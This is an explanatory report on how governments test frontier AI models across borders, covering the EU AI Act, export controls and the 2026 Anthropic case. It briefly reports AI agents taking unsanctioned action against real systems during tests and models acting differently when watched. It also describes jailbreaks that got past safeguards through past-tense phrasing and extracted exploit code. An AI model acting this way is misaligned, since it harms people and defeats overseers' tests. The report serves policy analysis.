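# International agreements for testing frontier AI systems deployed in other countries

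## Who tests a model built in one country and used in another

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build nearly all of them, and people in almost every country use them. Several governments now test these models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before release. The government of the country where a developer works usually has the best access to that developer, but a bad release could cause harm anywhere. International agreements on testing are attempts to divide the work between the country where a model is built and the countries where people use it.

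Take a company in California that trains a model and offers it over the internet. An engineer in Germany, a bank clerk in Kenya and a student in Japan open it in a browser. The model itself, meaning the billions of numbers (parameters) that training produced, stays on the company's servers, and only questions and answers cross the border. The United States is the home state, the country whose law governs the developer at its base. Germany, Kenya and Japan are host states: people and organisations there use the model, though the developer sits elsewhere. Pre-deployment testing means examining the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before the company releases it to users. (An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, raises different problems.)

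A government tester in Nairobi can open an account on release day, but by then the Kenyan public has the model too, and the tester sees only the finished product with every filter switched on. Earlier testing or deeper access requires the company's cooperation, and most governments have little to bargain with. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes how governments that host no frontier developer have to govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. These governments do have a market, and a domestic rule binds a foreign provider that sells or operates in the territory (*Beyond Training*, 2026). The Californian company sells in all three countries.

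### What a test consists of

Capability tests measure what a model can do for someone who intends harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent test that the data company Scale AI built with the US government's testing office and released in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were typically right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. They mostly answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially dual-use. Testers also want to measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. This is harder to measure, and NIST, the US standards agency, has a draft guide to it open for comment until February 2027.

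Testers then try to defeat the safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The outcome depends on who attacks, for how many rounds and with what access, so a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

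The rest of the assessment relies on reading documents. Developers hold their own test results and sometimes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. They also know what went into the training data and what went wrong during development, but they keep most of this private. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a remaining risk is acceptable.

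Tests can miss a dangerous capability until release, because models increasingly behave differently when a task looks like a test. Testing can also cause harm. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's testing institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The UK institute counted nineteen such events in ten runs. An agent with an internet connection can affect systems in other countries, so host states have an interest in how foreign testers run their tests as well as in the results.

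Some results from a test in California would probably hold in Kenya. If a model can plan a chemical synthesis in English, it can do so for an English speaker in Nairobi. But users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data. Ability also varies by language and country. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation across 83 languages that found substantially lower performance in non-Latin scripts and in languages with few digital resources. They also cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. Both studies predate 2026 and newer models may do better, but a test in English would not show whether they do.

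Infrastructure and law differ too. A cyber test measures attacks on particular software, and a Kenyan tester would want to include the mobile-money systems that handle much of the country's daily trade. An American team has less reason to copy those systems. German criminal law forbids some speech that is lawful in the United States, such as Holocaust denial, so testers in the two countries can measure the same output and reach different verdicts.

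### The testing bodies

In the United States, a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier AI models. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026, because an executive order that September told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's mandate, which includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical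 weapons.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on a budget of $10 million a year and had no permanent head as of November 2026, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). No law requires developers or federal agencies to heed it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July. Transformer also reported that in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models, though NIST's site still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. For a host state, the unpublished assessments matter most because they cover the American models its people use.

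The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times CAISSI's budget according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer. It has no regulatory powers either, but it is the closest existing example of a working host-state tester because it regularly examines American models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities that AISI found.

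For Germany, the main counterpart is the EU AI Office in Brussels. The office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, so it would deal with the Californian company about the model itself. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises member states and EU institutions and helps prepare certification schemes. It cannot approve or block a model, but it could help judge what a model's hacking ability means for European networks.

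The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects bodies of this kind. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it a year later, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany takes part only through the EU. The members run joint exercises, and in 2026 they finished their first best-practice guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and drawing out a model's full ability, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*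 (2026). The Network does not approve or forbid anything. Members also bring national interests to it. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the American office would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

These bodies usually have expertise but little power. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the authority to act on its findings. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. That could change, since Kenya is drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample.

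### What coordination would gain, and what it would cost

Bengio and colleagues name four problems that are harder to solve without strong international coordination, and the Californian model illustrates each. People in Kenya can be harmed by a decision that nobody there took part in. A developer can move to whichever country has the weakest requirements. Only some governments have skilled testers. And if Germany, Kenya and Japan each require a different test, the developer must pay for all three or skip a market, and the results may not be comparable.

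The same source also describes the drawbacks of coordination. Coordination limits what a government may decide for itself. It leaves fewer countries free to try different rules and learn from the results, and it makes it harder to fit rules to local culture, economy and institutions. Negotiations between countries with different priorities can also be slow, which is a problem when the technology improves from month to month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends no policy and leaves open where the benefits of coordination outweigh the drawbacks.

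Some writers doubt that international testing agreements can work. According to Schwab and colleagues, the analyst Anton Leicht argues that no international instrument can bind a US government that treats sovereignty over AI development as a strategic imperative. He argues that other countries should instead concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Schwab and colleagues also cite work from Chatham House, the London policy institute, which concludes that serious global coordination can't happen while private firms hold the data on what models can do, and will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis.

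These are good reasons to doubt that Washington would share the decision to release a model, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it would share evidence. American developers already include AISI's findings on their models in their own documents, and they started doing so without a treaty or a crisis.

### Four roles for the home state

The home state, where a model is built, can decide alone whether the model may be used abroad. In 2026 the US government put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. A host state can ban a model on its own soil, but it cannot obtain one that the home state withholds, and it may never see the evidence behind the decision. There may not be much evidence, since Transformer reports that the US government's testers were only peripherally involved in these cases and attributes the block on Mythos and Fable to a contest among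 people with influence over the president.

The US government could instead consult the host states, Germany, Kenya and Japan. It would tell them what it planned and why, hear their objections in good faith, and then decide. The host states would get advance warning and a chance to object, but no veto. How useful this is depends on practical matters, above all whether a host government has anyone who can understand a technical file and respond before the release date.

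A home state that acts as a facilitator goes further by arranging access, information or expertise for host-state testers. Kenyan testers, for example, could attack the safeguards in Swahili before release, with American help in setting up the test. Each host state does most of the work and makes its own decision about use in its territory.

CAISI looks like the natural office for this, since it is already the industry's main point of contact in the US government. But NIST says one of CAISI's tasks is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and by helping foreign testers, CAISI would be helping to gather evidence on which their governments might regulate. It might still do so if it thought that good tests would prevent clumsy rules, but a host state would be wise to ask whether CAISI is willing to help.

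Finally, governments can exchange results or accept each other's. They can do this formally through a mutual recognition agreement, under which countries accept each other's test data, findings or approvals. How much of its own judgment a host state gives up depends on which of these it accepts. Japan could use American test data on chemistry questions without paying to repeat the test and still draw its own conclusion, whereas accepting an American approval would mean accepting the American conclusion as well.

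A government can play several of these roles at once. The United States has a memorandum with the UK on sharing research and model testing, and it had one the same year it decided alone on Mythos and Fable.

### Treaty, memorandum and contract

Governments can put such an arrangement in different forms, which determine who has obligations to whom. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds the states that join it but does not by itself bind companies, so a US promise to open models to foreign testers would still need an American law or the developers' consent. No known treaty obliges a home state to share the testing of frontier models. The nearest is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Japan helped negotiate it, but no African state did, including Kenya.

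A memorandum of understanding usually records what two governments intend to do without creating a legal obligation. Officials can sign one in weeks and let it lapse just as easily. Some memoranda are binding, however, and others are between agencies of a single government, so the title alone does not show what kind of agreement a document is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on cross-border cooperation, among other things. Its criteria include a signed memorandum or joint statement, which is easy to count but does not show that any testing has taken place.

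A contract with a developer gives evaluators more direct access, because the developer has the model. The US office signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public had never seen. The agreements let government evaluators test a model before and after its release, in classified settings if necessary, and developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

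The agreements are voluntary for developers, and each is between one company and one government. NIST's announcement provides for evaluators from across the US government and mentions no foreign ones. A memorandum between Kenya and the United States would therefore give Kenyan testers little access to a company's model unless the company had also agreed to it.

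## When the host country's law reaches a foreign developer

A government that cannot get a developer's consent can pass a law instead. The European Union has done this for the most capable models, wherever their developers are based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine a company in California that refuses to let it examine such a model. The law is much easier to enforce against a company with assets or business in Europe.

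### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International lawyers split a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three powers. A state can make rules and decide whom they cover, judge cases under those rules through its courts and agencies, and enforce the rules, for example by seizing money or searching offices.

The German parliament could pass a statute on how a Californian company tests its models, and a German court might agree to hear a case under it. But German police could not enter the company's data centre in California unless the United States agreed. Two countries can regulate the same model, and companies often operate under both sets of rules. International law normally leaves enforcement to the state where it would take place, because two police forces cannot both be in charge of the same building.

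The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. In 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people aboard it. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a court there sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey could not try a foreigner for something he did aboard a French ship without a rule that allowed it. In 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, split six to six and decided for Turkey on its president's casting vote.

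According to the judgment, a state may not use its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, and this part of the judgment still stands. The judgment also gave states wide freedom to apply their laws and courts to people and acts abroad where no rule forbids it. Later treaties reversed the result for ship collisions, and many lawyers now think that a state needs a real link to whatever it wants to regulate.

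### Grounds for a rule that reaches abroad

Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. It covers acts that start abroad and finish at home, so Germany can argue that selling a model to a customer in Munich happens partly on its territory. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere, which in this case helps the United States. The protective principle covers acts abroad that threaten the state itself, such as forging its currency. A government might invoke it against a model that helps people attack its power grid, but that would be a stretch if the developer didn't intend such attacks.

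The effects doctrine is more useful to a host state because it lets the state regulate conduct abroad based on its effects at home. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026), a study of financial surveillance, lists effects, nationality and market access as established ways for legal authority to extend beyond territory.

The doctrine developed in competition law. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, an American appeals court applied US antitrust law to a cartel agreement that foreign aluminium producers had made abroad, because they had intended to affect imports into the United States and had done so. Other governments resented this for decades, and Britain passed a law in 1980 that let ministers forbid companies to comply with foreign laws applied in this way. The EU's Court of Justice adopted the doctrine more slowly. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), it held that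 foreign producers who had fixed prices abroad carried out their agreement in Europe when they sold there. In *Intel* (2017), it accepted that EU law can cover conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

Those three words would cause problems for a law on testing. A cartel has usually raised prices by the time a regulator acts, but a government wants to test a model before it harms anyone, when the government may not know whether the model is dangerous. It would therefore have to base its claim to jurisdiction on a risk of effects.

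### The EU AI Act for a developer with no EU office

The EU AI Act largely avoids this problem by tying its duties for models to the European market. If the Californian company wanted customers in Germany, it would be a provider under the Act even if it had no office or staff in the EU.

Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including a company established elsewhere, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the Union for the first time, under the definition in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Generally Speaking*, this includes offering the model for download, through cloud access, or inside a chatbot or app. The guidelines also cover a company that supplies its model to another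 firm that does any of these things, unless the company has clearly and unequivocally prohibited distribution and use in the EU. If the other firm ignores that ban, it takes on the provider's duties. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, whose interpretation is final.

Article 2 has a second test, for AI systems (the products built on models) whose output people use in the EU. This test could reach very far. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *The EU AI Act* (2026), gives the example of a single piece of AI-generated content made in the United States and shared on social media in Europe. The Commission has said that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself. The duties for frontier models depend on the market test instead.

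The company must appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before its first European sale, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* explains that the representative checks the technical documentation, supplies information and cooperates with the authorities. The Commission's AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the company. If the representative has reason to think that the company is breaking the Act, it must resign under Article 54 and immediately tell the AI Office why. The EU's courts can reach the representative, but the representative doesn't have the model, so a demand to see the model's parameters still has to be met in California.

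Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Commission expects developers to consider risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

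The company does this testing itself. Slaughter and May suggest that third-party testing could have greater force, especially when competition pushes developers to release quickly. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

*Article 91* lets the Commission request the company's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations.

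The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to ask for a model's source code and parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. Evaluators can get all the access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logging so that the developer cannot watch how the evaluators test the model. A foreign tester who depends on the developer's goodwill is in a much weaker position.

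Finally, *Article 93* lets the European Commission tell the company to fix a breach, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The two sides may talk first, and if the company offers commitments to deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

### Before release, or only afterwards?

The Act does not clearly let the Commission demand to evaluate models before their release in the region, although The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that it can. Article 92 gives access to a "general-purpose AI model" without mentioning release, and the definition of that term in Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. So Article 92 seems not to apply while the Californian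 company is still developing its model in the lab. If the company sells the model only to Americans, Article 2 keeps it out of scope anyway.

The European Commission could still argue that a model on its way to the EU market is already within its powers. Under its *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission when it is developing a model with systemic risk, which may be well before release. The Commission's guidelines also start a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training, and apply the provider's duties from then on. The argument would be stronger for a new version of a model that Europeans already use. No court has settled this, and the guidelines give only the Commission's own view.

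The implementing regulation comes closer to giving the Commission power over release. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must first make a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act. It could use this power against a company that had skipped its risk assessment, but not to test every new model routinely. The company might also argue in court that the Commission cannot give itself this power in an implementing regulation, which is meant to fill in the details of the Act.

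On the most natural reading, then, the Commission can compel an evaluation once a model is on the EU market, and can perhaps stop a release in an emergency. Before a model reaches the market, the Commission mostly sees paperwork about the developer's own tests. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains that companies that sign the code of practice commit to evaluating their models before release and reporting on those evaluations. Anything more requires the company's agreement. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months until the company agreed in June, when the enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

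### How large a fine, and who would collect it

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 100 million euros faces a maximum fine of 15 million, and a company with a turnover of 40 billion faces a maximum of 1.2 billion.

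The same maximum fine applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation and failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or 7.5 million euros for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such maximum. The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

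The percentage applies to worldwide turnover, so the company cannot lower the maximum fine by selling little in Europe. If European customers accounted for 1 billion euros of its 40 billion euro turnover, the maximum fine would exceed its annual European sales. A fine that large gives the company a strong reason to comply, but also a reason to leave the European market.

Collecting a fine from a foreign developer is harder than imposing it. National authorities in the EU can enforce a Commission fine against assets there, such as a bank account or money owed by a German customer, but American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. A company with almost nothing in Europe could refuse to pay, though it would then find it very hard to do business there again, so the threat of a fine works best against companies that want to stay in the European market.

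### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, but it gives the figure of more than 30 for the safety questions instead. Requesting information is much less than evaluating a model, but it was a sensible start because Article 92 lets the AI Office test for compliance only where the information it has gathered is insufficient.

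The Commission has been blunter in public. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a model that runs on its developer's own servers, a recall would mostly mean switching off European access.

The AI Office has few people for this work, and the right to inspect a model's parameters is of little use without experts who know what to look for. In May, Christoph described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of outside experts able to test them as even smaller. He cited a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

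Politics may also hold the Commission back. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Trade law might limit such threats, but the Commission would still have to weigh them before it fined an American developer. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The first months of enforcement don't show whether he is right, since asking questions is much less provocative than fining a developer a billion euros or ordering it to withdraw a popular model.

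### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, explicitly covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it is large enough, for instance if its service has a million Korean users a day. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry.

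Slaughter and May see similarities between South Korea's law and the EU's AI Act, including different duties for different levels of risk. The penalties are much lower than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any. A company with a turnover of 40 billion euros takes in that much in under twenty seconds. The fine would not lead such a company to comply, but the company might do so anyway to keep on good terms with a government whose market it values.

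China relies on control of its own network to enforce its rules against foreign developers. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator tells the relevant bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

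China can block a foreign model without help from the developer or its government, because the blocking happens entirely on Chinese territory. But blocking is a poor way to get a model tested. A blocked developer has little reason to show its model to the Chinese authorities, and some American companies don't want the Chinese market anyway. OpenAI, for example, cut off access to its API from China in July 2024.

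### Leaving the market, or selling it something else

A developer can avoid the EU's duties by clearly prohibiting distribution and use of its model in the EU, according to the guidelines. It can also release a model in the United States first and in Europe later, or leave out some features. The law firm Slaughter and May expects that the Act could prevent or delay some releases to European customers. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

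The EU can impose conditions on the sale of a model, but it can't make a foreign company sell there. If the company keeps its model out, the host state loses the model's benefits, and its testers lose their legal claim to examine it. If the model is dangerous, keeping it out protects people from some of the harm, though an attacker in another country can still use it against European targets.

A company can also sell a different version in Europe, but this can be expensive. Changing the model itself for one region means running separate copies, which Slaughter and May note often takes prohibitive amounts of computing power. Putting a filter in front of the same model is much cheaper. How far European law changes what people get in Kenya or Japan therefore depends largely on whether the company has to change the model or only add a filter.

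### Do EU rules spread abroad?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way strict EU product standards raise standards in other markets. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* identifies her account as the source of the idea that the AI Act will set a global standard. The effect needs no treaty, because a company that must meet a strict rule in a large market may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere than to make two.

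AI developers may find it easier to limit compliance to one market than companies did under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, according to an argument that Schwab and colleagues credit to Christoph. To satisfy the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems in which they stored and processed personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for the rest of the world. An AI developer, however, can run the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and other customers whatever their own law requires. This costs little because the main expense is building the model, which the developer has already paid for.

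The argument has an exception for frontier models, since a duty to reduce risk may eventually force developers to change the model itself. Iradukunda, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, goes further, arguing that because all the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, customising models for each market would cost too much, and the code becomes the baseline everywhere for the companies that sign it.

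Each side is right about part of what the Act requires. If the Californian company retrains its model so that it no longer helps people make a pathogen, and sells that version everywhere, Kenyans get the safer model too. If the company writes a 200-page risk assessment for the AI Office, Kenyans may get nothing from it, since the company can keep it confidential. Tests fall between these two cases. The company needs to run a test only once, but a Kenyan official learns the result only if someone shares it.

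The best evidence so far that the EU's rules spread abroad concerns labelling. Anthropic put a watermark in the text its models produce worldwide and explicitly linked this to the AI Act. Slaughter and May, which calls the overall picture "mixed", points out that the company may have wanted to avoid the cost of running separate models by region. That would still be a Brussels effect, which is supposed to work by making one version cheaper than two. But a watermark costs little and removes no dangerous capability, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would give up a valuable capability worldwide to satisfy the EU.

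Other governments could also use paperwork prepared for the EU, if they found it useful. Christoph argues in his essay on the EU's leverage that the AI Office should require a standard summary of each evaluation, listing the model version, the testers' access and their methods. A Japanese regulator could then decide whether the test was good enough, and the company would not have to prepare separate paperwork for every country.

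*Brussels Side-Effect* warns that the Act's weaknesses in protecting fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law could spread to other countries along with its rules. Testing rules could also spread in a weak form. A government that copied Article 55 without Article 92 would require developers to test their own models but have no way to check the results.

Kenya could copy both articles and the fine, but it doesn't have the EU's market of 450 million consumers. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would probably exceed everything a frontier developer earns in Kenya, and the developer could respond by leaving. Kenya would be in a stronger position if it acted with other African countries, because the developer would then have a larger market to lose.

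## How the home country's law controls use abroad

A home state can put pressure on a developer even if its market is small, because the company's offices, servers and executives are there. If the US government forbids a Californian company to serve customers in Kenya, American courts can enforce the ban and Kenya has no say in it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold its two most capable models from all foreigners, and within hours no one could use them, including Americans.

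### Exports, re-exports and deemed exports

The legal tool was export control, which began with weapons and now also covers "dual-use" goods, software and technical knowledge, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporting a controlled item requires a licence, which the government can refuse or attach conditions to. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules risks up to twenty years in prison, which helps explain why companies comply before they challenge a rule.

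If a model's parameters are a controlled item, sending a copy from the Californian company to a partner in Germany is an export. If the German partner passes the copy to a firm in Kenya, that is a re-export, and the partner may need an American licence for it. Passing it to another firm in Germany is an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence. If a Japanese engineer gets access to the parameters at the company's office in California, US law treats this as an export to Japan, which lawyers call a "deemed export". This rule is awkward for AI companies because they hire researchers from all over the world.

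Until 2026 these controls affected AI mostly through chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would also have covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the rule sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment. Germany and Japan were among the eighteen, and Kenya was in the middle tier. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

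Commerce can also act without a general rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce does not publish the letters, and they often come before a public rule.

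China has export controls of its own. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. It could restrict its companies' future AI models in the same way.

### Why the presumption against extraterritoriality doesn't help

American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. In the leading modern case, *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, claiming that the bank's mortgage business in Florida had produced false figures. The Supreme Court ruled against them because nothing in the securities-fraud statute clearly indicated that it applied abroad. The Court held that the statute covered only shares listed on American exchanges or bought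 in the United States.

In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the US Supreme Court set out a two-step test for whether a statute covers conduct abroad. A court first asks whether Congress clearly and affirmatively indicated that the statute applies abroad. If it didn't, the court asks whether the conduct the statute focuses on took place in the United States. The European Community had accused an American tobacco company of laundering money for drug traffickers. Parts of the racketeering statute do apply abroad, but the European Community lost because the statute gives private plaintiffs a claim only for injuries suffered in the United States.

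An export statute easily passes the first step because it would be pointless if it applied only inside the country. The Export Control Reform Act expressly covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, by foreigners as well as Americans. The presumption against extraterritoriality is only a way of working out what Congress meant, so it can't protect a host state from a law that Congress meant to apply there. The presumption would matter more for a future American testing law, which would cover tests at a data centre in Japan only if Congress made that clear.

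Host states have sometimes resisted in other ways. In 1982 President Reagan extended American controls on gas equipment for a Soviet pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign firms using American technology. European governments called this illegal, and several told their companies to deliver anyway. Britain used the 1980 law that it had passed to counter American antitrust claims. Reagan lifted the controls that November.

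That resistance worked because the turbines were in Scotland and France, where British and French ministers could give orders. A hosted AI model runs on its developer's servers, or on those of an American cloud company. If access were cut off, German firms could not keep using the model even if their government ordered them to.

### Voluntary tests before release

Export controls can stop a model from going abroad, but they don't give the government a way to find out whether the model is dangerous. The United States relies on developers' consent for that, as in CAISI's voluntary agreements.

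President Trump added a second voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

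The 30 days therefore run before the first limited release, which may come well before the public one. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Rubin, Gass and colleagues calculate in their guide to the order that agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme.

The order gives host states no role. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of these models, but no foreign governments. A Japanese official, for example, wouldn't learn a model's score or even what the test measured. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency, and that their own governments may object. The order is therefore a poor starting point for shared testing, although it doesn't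 stop the United States from sharing results with allies under another arrangement.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. This limit applies only to this part of the order, so it doesn't rule out licence requirements under other powers. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers untouched, and Commerce used one of them ten days later.

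### The Anthropic case, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. In the weeks before the release, the US government, the UK's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

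Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable to point out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration heard of this and asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both his account and Anthropic's.

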